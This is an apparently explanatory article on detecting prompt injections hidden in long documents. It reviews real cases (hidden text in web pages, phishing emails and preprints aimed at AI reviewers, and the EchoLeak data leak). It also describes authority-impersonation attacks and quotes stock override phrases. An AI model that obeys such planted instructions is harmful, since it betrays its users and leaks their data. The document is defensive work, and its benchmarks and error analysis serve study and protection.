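# Detecting a small malicious instruction buried inside long benign documents

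## What a buried instruction is and why length makes it hard to find

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the model will later read as data, such as a web page, an email or a file. The model may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, contrast this with direct injection, where the user is the attacker rather than the victim. The injected instruction is often only a sentence or two long, while the document around it may run to dozens of harmless pages. A detector, meaning any system that scores a document for the presence of such an instruction, has to process the whole document.

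Language models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A hundred tokens of English is about 75 words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. It has grown from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands or more, so people now give models complete papers, email threads and code repositories rather than extracts.

Everything in that window forms one sequence. An application that reviews papers, for example, joins the developer's instruction (list the strengths and weaknesses, give a rating) to the text of the paper and passes the result to the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this step, where the application mixes trusted and untrusted natural language without reliably preserving the boundary between them. Older software had a comparable problem with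 SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Programmers could deal with that by removing or encoding the characters that let data pass for commands. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for cleaning long inputs, explains that this remedy does not carry over because no special character separates instructions from data in ordinary language. A filter therefore has to work out what a passage is for. "Send the summary to the address below" may be an attack or a line from a colleague's email that the user wants summarized.

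Developers mark which text comes from whom and train models to give the developers' own instructions precedence. This makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but it can still do so because the precedence is a learned tendency, not a rule that the software enforces. Injections become more effective when they imitate a model's own role markers, as Lin (2025) notes in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *LongPIBench*, a set of tests built on long documents, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that one simple attack succeeded 61% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, averaged over four tasks, compared with 8% when the documents contained no injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem can't be solved once and then left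 alone.

### Web pages, emails and files

The best evidence on how often such text occurs comes from the public web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from the Common Crawl archive, added results from two scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. In the archive alone, about eight pages in a million were affected. This is a lower bound, because the search started from known phrasings and would miss instructions worded differently. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata.

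The largest group of these instructions told the model to produce garbage, and several thousand were meant to keep automated readers away from personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were aimed at extracting data. Google ran a similar sweep and found plenty of pranks and search-engine promotion but little sophistication. It also measured a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

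In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page carried hidden text meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 found 24 separate injection attempts on the page, using zero-size fonts, off-screen positioning, transparent text and scripts that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker.

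Attackers can reach a particular person's AI assistant by email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analyzed in October 2026. The message looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body, as bait for the human reader. It also contained hidden text that could lead the reader's AI assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Vendor accounts differ on how common these attacks are. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media* calls injection against automated mailbox managers mostly proof of concept, yet on 26 October 2026 the company also published an account of an invoice fraud campaign with an injection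 aimed at email AI agents.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organization's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes how an outsider's email could get past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier and make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user clicking anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation of customers.

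Of the places an instruction can be buried, files tend to have the longest surrounding text. In July 2025 Lin identified 18 preprints on arXiv that contained hidden instructions, in white or microscopic type, for AI reviewers to write a favourable report. Some were a single short sentence, and a few were a full outline of the desired review. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound because authors could insert such text for the confidential review stage and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

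The evidence on whether the hidden text worked is mixed. Lin found no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real hidden prompts and could not show that it had any effect, because the model also gave the paper a very high rating without it. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of reported weaknesses across several review systems, and Lin cites an experiment in which manipulation raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the model, the wording and what the user asked for.

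Résumés and code carry the same risk. Khodayari and colleagues counted 48 instructions on the web that promoted a job candidate to automated screeners. Barracuda describes how poisoned web documentation could make a coding assistant insert a line that leaks credentials. Geng and colleagues describe the equivalent attack through a code repository.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A detector usually produces a score, and an operator chooses a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Suppose that a detector reads 1,000 documents, of which 100 contain an injected instruction, and gives these results:

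| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked documents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean documents | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacked documents that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses, 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean documents that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. The FPR is different from the share of flagged documents that are clean, which is 45 out of 125 in the table, or 36%.

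Neither error rate means much alone, because a detector can reach an FNR of zero by flagging everything or an FPR of zero by flagging nothing. Raising the threshold removes some of the 45 false alarms but usually loses some of the 80 catches too.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model follows the injected instruction. Suppose that without a detector, the model follows the instruction in 30 of the 100 attacked documents, for an ASR of 30%. If the application discards every flagged document, the ASR falls to between 0 and 20%, depending on how many of the 20 missed documents are among those 30. Recall alone doesn't determine the ASR. Chen and colleagues therefore report detection rates, the rate at which a method removes the instruction, and the ASR separately.

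An ASR also needs a baseline. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one model approved 13% of code changes that contained no injection, so an approval after an attack is not always caused by the attack. *Publish to Perish* had the same problem with its generous reviewer.

Detecting an instruction and resisting it are thus different abilities, and a system can have one without the other. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models, using instructions like those they had found on the web. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. A perfect detector would still have flagged all of those pages, including the great majority that did no harm. A model that only ignores an instruction doesn't warn the user that someone planted it, and the next model to read the document may follow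 it.

The low figures from the web offer little reassurance, because most of those instructions were crude, repeated templates that told a summarizer to drop its task. Liu and colleagues wrote theirs for the task at hand, and the most effective posed as a message from someone in authority, such as a conference organizer or a hiring manager. When GPT-4o read email threads, an attack using stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions succeeded 3% of the time, while the message from a supposed authority succeeded 69% of the time. Messages in an official tone may also be harder to detect because they resemble the surrounding prose more closely than the stock phrases do.

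### What changes when the document grows

An injected instruction of 30 tokens, about two short sentences, makes up 10% of a 300-token passage but only 0.3% of a 10,000-token paper. Both lengths are realistic. Liu and colleagues note that earlier tests of prompt injection mostly used inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens, while an academic paper can exceed 10,000.

Length does not appear to make the model that reads the paper overlook the instruction. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack and the model fixed and varied only how much of the paper the model received. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with the abstract alone, 93% with two further sections and 98% with the full paper. The rise is too small to count as a finding in a sample of this size, but there is no sign that the extra harmless text protected the model, even though it gave a detector far more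 to read.

Detection is hard for two reasons. The first is dilution, the weakening of a detection signal as benign text is added around a fixed injected instruction. A simple detector might score each token, close to 1 for injected text and close to 0 for everything else, and then average the scores. The 30 injected tokens raise the average by about 0.10 in the short passage and by about 0.003 in the paper. Clean documents also vary in their average scores, and an instruction manual full of commands will score higher than a novel. If that ordinary variation is about 0.02, the attacked passage stands out, but the attacked paper is indistinguishable from clean documents. Any threshold low enough to catch the paper would also flag many clean documents.

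Few detectors use a plain average. The classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained, for example, classify a document using a single internal vector computed from the whole text. Such a network can learn to give suspicious words more weight than a plain average would, but 30 tokens still have to detectably change a vector that thousands of other tokens also affect.

Instead of summarizing the whole document, a detector can check small pieces and raise an alarm if any one of them looks like an attack. In a piece of 300 tokens, the instruction is back to 10% of the text. But length has a second effect, which is that more pieces mean more chances for a false alarm. A paper of 10,000 tokens contains about 33 such pieces, and if the paper is clean, the detector has to be right about all of them. Even a detector that rarely makes a mistake on a single piece can therefore flag clean documents often,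 and more often the longer they are.

Real documents contain plenty of text that can cause such errors. Khodayari and colleagues started with 31,206 matches for known injection phrases, but roughly half were harmless text in tutorials, documentation, source-code examples, and news reports about prompt injection. Most of Google's naive detections were also benign, and many came from research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Short passages rarely contain such text, but a long manual or security report may contain a lot of it.

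The two effects create a trade-off for the designer. Reading the document as a whole requires fewer decisions, but it averages the instruction with the benign text around it, which makes the instruction harder to detect. Reading the document in pieces reduces this problem, but it requires many more decisions, each of which can be wrong.

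## Deciding what must be caught and how many false alarms are tolerable

A detector needs a definition of what it should catch. Ordinary documents are full of commands addressed to people, such as an email request to reply by Friday or a lease clause requiring the tenant to give notice. Some security articles also quote real attacks word for word. Researchers call a clean document that resembles an attack a hard negative. The definition determines which of these documents count as clean, so it affects both recall and the false positive rate before anyone trains a model.

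### Labelling by wording, position or intent

The simplest definition relies on wording. *VIGIL* (2026), a defence for AI agents (models that use software tools on a user's behalf), includes a prompt that tells a model to clean tool descriptions by deleting any sentence containing "must", "should", "please" or a plain command. That may do little harm in a tool description, but in the lease it would delete the tenant's obligations. Classifiers can also learn a wording rule without anyone writing it. According to *InjecGuard* (2024), even advanced detectors had learned to use words such as "ignore" as a shortcut for judging text malicious, and flagged harmless sentences that contained them.

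A definition based on position treats any instruction in the user's request as legitimate and any instruction in the data as an attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that most existing detectors work this way. Its counterexample is a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". This advice is an instruction in the data, but the user wanted it.

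Labelling by intent means judging a clause by whom it addresses and what it is meant to make them do. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their keyword matches from the web this way, counting a match only if it worked as an instruction to an automated model or agent, rather than as description, quotation or explanation. *CommandSans* (2025) applies the idea within a single email. Its sample message tells John to mail an application and make a payment by the end of the week, but the only text labelled is a note telling an email assistant to summarize the bank statements in the inbox and send them to an outside address.

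Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a dataset around intent, with 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. Most of the prompts consist of a task, such as summarizing, and a short everyday document in quotation marks. Akhi inserted one clause either inside the quoted document or after it. A request to reveal the developer's hidden instructions counts as malicious in both places. A request asking a person to correct a due date is benign inside the document, and a request to keep the reply brief is benign after it. A rule based only on position classifies 54.4% of these prompts correctly, barely better than chance. The benign clauses also reuse "ignore", "disregard", "forget" and "override", and a separate category of hard negatives contains questions on topics such as ignoring whitespace in a programming language.

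Akhi then trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that many detectors build on. With a random split between training and test prompts, its accuracy was 100%. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training (encoded text, instructions split across two variables, and languages other than English), accuracy fell to 75.5%. The classifier caught 533 of 811 attacks (66% recall) and flagged 24 of 418 clean prompts (a 6% FPR). In a repeat of the experiment, it correctly passed all 20 hard negatives, which contain attack vocabulary, but flagged about a fifth of the harmless instructions addressed to people inside documents, such as "reply by Friday".

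Adding 24 examples of the encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test restricted to those attacks and the clean prompts. The classifier also learned to treat encoding as a sign of an attack, because every encoded prompt in training had been one. On a separate set of harmless encoded prompts, the share it correctly passed fell from 92% to 9%. Labelling by intent makes the labels correct, but a classifier will still learn an easier rule if the training data allows one. The remedy is to include clean examples in every form that the attacks take. Akhi's classifier read at most 256 tokens, so these results are not evidence about dilution.

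Jia and colleagues label each input by whether it contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, an instruction that supports it, or no instruction. This handles the grammar checker correctly, and error rates on their own benchmark, which GPT-4o wrote, were a few percent at most. However, the detector needs to know the user's request. An operator can't scan an archive in advance, because a document that is clean for one task may count as attacked for another.

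Measured recall depends on what counts as an attack. BIPIA, a public collection of attacks for insertion into emails, tables and code, includes requests for harmless but unrelated tasks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) dropped categories such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) kept the unrelated tasks as attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector trained on BIPIA material caught 93% of them, the next best caught 39%, and every other method caught 20% or less. Most detectors would therefore score better under Biswas's definition.

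Notices from website owners telling AI systems to keep away from copyrighted text are harder to classify, because they try to change what the model does but may have a legitimate purpose. For a detector that protects an agent, the broader definition seems safer. It counts any clause that addresses the model, does not come from the user and tries to change the task. A stranger who can make the agent recommend a book may be able to make it do something worse. A detector for a system that can only summarize could reasonably exempt such notices. Either way, the people labelling the data need the decision in writing before they start.

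### Testing on hard negatives

A detector can score very well on an ordinary test set and still fail on hard negatives. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 still flagged about a third of the benign, security-related prompts taken from public collections. They then tried every possible threshold on the three detectors they had trained. None reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of those prompts, and the lowest rates were between 23% and 28%.

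Training on hard negatives nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts that resembled the added examples, but the false alarm rate on prompts from outside sources stayed far above 10%. Shire and Kim did not test whether hard negatives from those same sources would close the gap. Their test sets contain a high share of difficult cases, so the figures don't estimate the false alarm rate on everyday traffic.

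Larger models have the same problem on web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 38,675 attacked pages with copies that lacked only the injection, so both versions had the same button labels and help text. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to find injections, had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models but flagged 14% to 15% of the clean copies. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5% but had a lower F1. A far smaller detector trained on such pairs had a higher F1 than either and flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of the clean copies, depending on the page format.

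### When attacks are rare

Whether an FPR of 5%, or even 1%, is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 100,000 documents pass through a detector and 10 of them contain an injected instruction. With a recall of 90%, the detector catches 9. The number of false alarms depends on the other 99,990 documents:

| FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
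| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

At an FPR of 1%, a reviewer would check about 112 alarms for each real attack found. Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 10 attacks would still produce 1,000 false alarms, and only 1% of its alarms would be real.

If *b* is the share of documents that are attacked (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the FPR, the share of alarms that are real is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When attacks are rare, about half the alarms are real if *f* equals *rb*, which here is 0.009%. The tolerable FPR is therefore of the same order as the base rate.

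The base rate in the example is higher than on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found about eight affected pages in a million. At that rate, even an FPR of 0.01% would give about 100 false alarms for every 7 correct ones. Pages that a filter has already picked out are more often malicious, but most are still harmless. BrowseSafe++ started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a browser agent had read in everyday use and that a classifier or keyword rules had picked out. A vote among three large models then kept only 5.3% of them as real injections.

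### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Accuracy, the share of all documents that a detector classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. In the example above, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% FPR has an accuracy of about 99.0%, which is lower than the roughly 99.99% accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm.

A more useful measure starts from the FPR that an operator can afford, finds the threshold that produces it, and reports the recall at that threshold. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, built a benchmark and a detector around this measure. Their clean data includes chat messages as well as text from applications. They labelled every chat message clean, on the grounds that users are unlikely to attack themselves. The training and test data came from different sources, and the attacks in each used different linking phrases, so a detector could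 not succeed by memorizing them. They then measured recall at four FPRs:

| Detector | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (8 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

The best detector lost half its recall when the allowed false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.05%. In 100,000 documents containing 10 attacks, it would catch 9 or 10 with 1,000 false alarms, or about 5 with 50 false alarms.

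Older evaluations often reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard 0.765, yet InjecGuard caught more attacks at an FPR of 1%. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too many clean inputs to be usable.

The PromptShield figures are somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, which they later said they should not have done. The test set had about 24,000 items, so an FPR of 0.05% corresponds to at most 12 false alarms, and a few more or fewer would change the result noticeably. Verifying a very low FPR requires a very large set of clean documents.

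In October 2026, Liu applied the same measure to fifteen detectors, using text that software tools return to an agent. At an FPR of 1%, the best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of attacks on one agent benchmark and all of them on another. PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA material, caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2% on the first agent benchmark. Good recall at a low FPR on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of good recall on another. Liu too set the thresholds on the test data and used only fixed attacks, so a determined attacker would do better against these detectors.

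The false alarm rate also varied with the type of text. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the clean tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 67% on the other. An operator has to measure this rate on the documents the system will read.

### Turning costs into weights

Instead of fixing a target FPR, developers can express a preference between misses and false alarms by weighting each kind of error and choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) for activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. Their probes detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, but the method also applies to detecting injected instructions. They weighted the FPR on ordinary traffic at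 50, the FNR at 5 and the FPR on hard negatives at 2. They explain that attacks are very rare and that ordinary requests should almost never raise an alarm, whereas an occasional alarm on a hard negative is acceptable.

The weight given to misses can change which threshold is better, as an invented example shows. The looser of two thresholds has an FPR of 1% on ordinary documents and 20% on hard negatives, and an FNR of 10%, so its total is 50 × 1 + 2 × 20 + 5 × 10 = 140. The stricter has FPRs of 0.1% and 8% and an FNR of 30%, for a total of 5 + 16 + 150 = 171. The looser threshold is better because its total is lower. If misses had a weight of only 1, the totals would be 100 and 51, and the stricter threshold would be better. Kramár and colleagues began with a weight of 1 for misses and changed it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. Such weights are judgements, and it is reasonable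 to revise them after seeing their consequences.

The weights of 50 for FPR and 5 for FNR apply to rates, not individual documents, so a false alarm doesn't count as ten times as bad as a miss. With 10 attacks in 100,000 documents, one percentage point of FPR is about 1,000 false alarms, and ten points of FNR is one missed attack. These are equal after weighting, so at this base rate one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

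An operator can also derive the weights from costs. Suppose, at the same base rate, that each false alarm wastes 50 cents of someone's time and that the model follows 30% of the instructions the detector misses. If the model only writes summaries and a corrupted one costs $5, missing all ten attacks would cost $15, as much as 30 false alarms. A detector with an FPR above 0.03% would therefore cost more than it could save.

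If the model is an agent that can spend money and a successful attack costs $20,000, each miss costs $6,000 on average, as much as 12,000 false alarms. The weight on misses then rises from 5 to about 60, while the weight on ordinary false alarms stays at 50. An FPR of 1% would cost $500 in wasted time, while catching 9 of the 10 attacks would save $54,000. For an agent that can send email, the cost of a miss depends on what the mailbox contains, but nobody can recall leaked data, so the weight on misses should be closer to the payment case than to the summary case.

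The share of missed instructions that the model follows matters as much as the damage they do. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, injections copied from real web pages succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. After an automated attacker rewrote them in response to each failure, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. An agent that controls money gives attackers a reason to make that effort, and probably raises the base rate of attacks too, so the error weights for such an agent should assume the higher range. For hard negatives, a weight of 2 suits a service whose users rarely read about prompt injection, but not a security company, where articles on the subject are ordinary traffic.

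Changing the weights can't recover every miss. Biswas tested three released detectors on several kinds of attack and found that the attacks these detectors missed had average scores within 0.01 of zero, which means they were classed as safe with near certainty. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch few of them, and lowering it enough to catch many would probably also flag a large share of clean documents.

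### What happens after an alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Blocking the document is the most harmful response, because the user loses all of it. An agent typically reads several documents for each task, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. Liu found that a detector that flagged 3.5% of clean tool outputs would have stopped 12% of tasks, and one that flagged 30% would have stopped 69%. An operator who blocks documents should therefore set the tolerable false-alarm rate as a share of tasks stopped. Blocking also lets attackers keep a document from being read by planting an obvious injection in it.

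Stripping removes only the suspicious passage. A false alarm then removes a sentence rather than a whole document, so a higher FPR is tolerable, provided that the sentence didn't matter. If it asked for a reply by Friday, the user may never learn of the request. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that a general-purpose remover might wrongly delete legal text containing "shall", but notes that CommandSans caused no significant loss of usefulness in its own tests. Some systems rewrite every document. PromptArmor, as *No More, No Less* (2026) describes it, rewrites only those that a detector has flagged, which takes less computation but lets the original text through whenever the detector misses an attack.

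A warning leaves the document intact and takes only a moment to read, so each false alarm does little harm. But a warning protects only if someone reads it before the model acts, so it suits a summary better than an agent working unattended. People also learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always wrong. At the base rate in the example, someone whose assistant reads 200 documents a day would encounter one attack every 50 days. Over those 50 days, an FPR of 1% would produce about 100 false warnings, or two a day, while an FPR of 0.1% would produce about 10.

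If the system asks the user to decide, the number of false alarms is calculated the same way, but each one is more disruptive because the task stops until the user answers. The system can ask less often by waiting until the model has read a flagged document and then tries to do something consequential, such as sending a message or making a payment. Users would then never see most false alarms, so the detector could run at a higher FPR than a system that blocks could tolerate, which would raise its recall. The question has to show the suspicious passage and the proposed action so that the user has a basis for deciding.

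## How existing detectors perform on long documents

Several free detectors do well on short passages, but three research papers found that on long documents, most of them either flag nearly every document or miss nearly every attack. The papers share authors at Pennsylvania State University, so their results are not fully independent.

### What each detector looks for

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the widely used detectors and introduces a new one. The simplest are small language models fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify a text as clean or attacked. Meta built PromptGuard, which now has two versions, from a multilingual DeBERTa. ProtectAI used DeBERTa-v3, and other developers used DistilBERT. In the paper's tests, PromptGuard and ProtectAI's detector each took about a hundredth of a second per text.

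Known-answer detection gives a language model a task with a known answer, such as repeating a code word, followed by the document. If the model repeats the code word, the detector treats the document as clean. Otherwise, an instruction in the document has presumably diverted the model, and the detector flags it. DataSentinel improves the model by searching for injections that escape detection and training the model to catch them. It takes about 0.75 seconds per text.

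Attention Tracker uses a language model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the token the model is processing. In a clean input, the last token gives substantial weight to the user's instruction. An injected instruction draws some of that weight away, so the detector flags the input when the weight falls below a threshold.

PIShield, introduced by Zou and colleagues, is an activation probe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the document, and the probe takes the internal vector *h* that one of the model's middle layers produces at the last token. It then computes a probability σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned weights and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. PIShield flags the document if this probability is above 0.5. The idea is that a model trained to follow instructions must represent internally whether a text contains one.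 When Zou and colleagues tried a version of Llama without instruction training, no layer worked well.

Length should cause different errors in different detectors. A classifier or a probe raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack, so it misses the attack if benign text weakens those signs. Known-answer detection and Attention Tracker raise an alarm when a sign of normal behaviour disappears. A long document could make a model fail to repeat the code word, or spread its attention more thinly, even without an attack, so length should cause these two methods to produce false alarms rather than misses.

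### Error rates on long documents

Liu and colleagues published the most detailed test, LongPIBench, in August 2026. It covers four tasks: reviewing a paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarizing an email thread. For each task they generated 100 documents with GPT-5, building each one in stages to keep it coherent. They also collected real documents, including rejected conference submissions, résumés from a job site, code changes from GitHub and emails from Enron. Most documents are thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long.

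All the detectors were tested on the same type of attack, a message supposedly from an authority. The version for papers is written as if it came from the conference chairs. It lists awards the paper has won, calls for a score of 8 or 9 and says that any other score would break the rules. It is about 130 words long, compared with 11 for the plainest attack in the benchmark, a single sentence. In a 10,000-token paper, the message would make up about 1.7% of the text, so the detectors had considerably more text to find than one buried sentence.

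The table gives the FPR and then the FNR on the generated documents, in percent:

| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43 / 3 | 35 / 0 | 43 / 21 | 23 / 19 |
| DataSentinel | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 77 / 14 | 54 / 0 |
| Known-answer detection | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
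| DeBERTa classifier (ProtectAI) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Embedding classifier | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| PromptGuard | 4 / 62 | 0 / 42 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 37 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 75 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 73 / 5 |
| PIShield | 0 / 34 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 13 |

If the two rates add up to 100%, the detector is no better than chance, because flagging documents at random gives the same total. Four of the nine detectors performed at chance on every task, and DataSentinel did so on papers. Attention Tracker distinguished attacked documents from clean ones, but it flagged between a quarter and nearly half of the clean ones, which is far too many when attacks are rare.

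PIShield comes closest to being usable. It caught between 15% and 87% of the attacks, depending on the task, and flagged none of the 400 clean documents. But with a sample of that size, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, and at that rate false alarms would greatly outnumber correct ones.

The detectors performed similarly on real documents, so their failures are not limited to text written by GPT-5. PIShield again raised no false alarms but missed 18% to 74% of attacks. DataSentinel flagged 63% to 100% of the clean documents. PromptGuard missed a third of the attacks in résumés and all of those in emails.

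Geng and colleagues had already found the same kind of failure while testing PISanitizer. They used six task sets from LongBench, a public benchmark with inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, such as government reports, news stories, research papers and code. They placed an instruction at a random point in each document, along with stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every document, clean or attacked. PromptGuard flagged no clean documents but missed 50% of the attacks in news stories and 84% to 99% of those in the other five sets.

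This attack used the kind of wording that a classifier should recognize most easily, so subtle language is unlikely to explain why PromptGuard missed it in these tests, though it could still explain PromptGuard's misses in LongPIBench.

### Whether length is the cause

Although these results come from long documents, length may not have caused the errors. The threshold, the type of text, or the way a detector handles documents that exceed its input limit could each produce the same figures.

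Liu and colleagues do not state which thresholds they used. If each detector ran at its default setting, the table contains only one of the many combinations of FPR and FNR that the detector could achieve. PIShield, for example, raised no false alarms, so a threshold below 0.5 might have caught more attacks while adding few false alarms. PromptGuard 2 might have flagged fewer clean documents at a higher threshold. Known-answer detection is less adjustable, because the model either repeats the code word or doesn't.

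Adjusting the threshold might not solve the problem. Zou and colleagues varied the thresholds on four sets of short texts and found no setting that gave either PromptGuard or Attention Tracker low error rates on all four. The right threshold depended on the type of text, even among short texts.

Some small classifiers also can't read a long document in one pass. An operator has to truncate the document or split it, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of 10,000-token documents, each with an instruction at a random position. About 95% of the instructions would fall outside the text it reads, so its FNR would be about 95% even if it recognized every attack it read.

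Liu and colleagues do not describe how they handled documents longer than a detector's input limit in their main test. They tried splitting the documents in a separate experiment, which suggests that the detectors in the table received them whole. If the software then dropped the text past the limit, some of the misses occurred because the instruction was never processed, not because the benign text diluted it. Truncation would also produce miss rates roughly as high as PromptGuard's on LongBench, but Geng and colleagues do not say whether it happened.

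Zou and colleagues did state their procedure. They split any document that exceeded a detector's limit and counted it as attacked if the detector flagged any part. They also tested the same detectors on short and long texts:

| Detector | FPR, short | FPR, long | FNR, short | FNR, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 53–100% | 0% |
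| TaskTracker | 0–5% | 71–86% | 9–69% | 22–34% |
| InjecGuard | 0–2% | 13–33% | 33–100% | 65–91% |
| DeBERTa classifier (ProtectAI) | 1–23% | 13–22% | 81–100% | 69–89% |
| PromptGuard | 10–93% | 33–35% | 0% | 0% |
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |

The ranges cover four sets of short texts and two sets of long documents of up to 10,000 words each. TaskTracker compares a model's internal states before and after the model reads the data. The two FNR columns are not directly comparable because the short texts contained eight types of attack and the long documents only one.

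Length is the most likely cause of the false alarms from DataSentinel and Attention Tracker. Both flagged almost no clean short texts and almost every clean long one. The type of text probably can't explain this difference, because one short set and one long set both consist of encyclopedia passages. TaskTracker also measures departures from normal behaviour, and its false alarms rose steeply too. We would expect these results if long text disturbs the normal behaviour that the detectors check for.

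The DeBERTa classifier missed every attack in LongPIBench, but it also missed 81% to 100% of the attacks in the short texts, so length does not explain its failure. It would probably have missed the authority message in a short email as well. Unfamiliar text can also cause false alarms, even when it is short. PromptGuard flagged 93% of the clean texts in one short set, and the DeBERTa classifier flagged 23% of lists of multiple-choice answers.

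PromptGuard's results depend heavily on how the researchers ran it. When Zou and colleagues split the long documents, it caught every attack but also flagged about a third of the clean documents. In the other two papers, it flagged almost no clean documents but missed many attacks. Splitting is one likely reason for the difference. Another is that Zou and colleagues removed PromptGuard's label for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules), which is separate from its label for injections.

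The published details also do not explain why Attention Tracker flagged 98% to 100% of clean long documents in two of the papers but only 17% to 53% in LongPIBench. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore give little weight to a published error rate unless the paper states the threshold and how the researchers handled excess text.

### Why PIShield did better in its own tests

On long documents, PIShield missed at most 2% of attacks in tests by Zou and colleagues, but up to 85% in LongPIBench. Yupei Liu is the lead author of LongPIBench, is also an author of PIShield, and led the work on DataSentinel, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain this difference.

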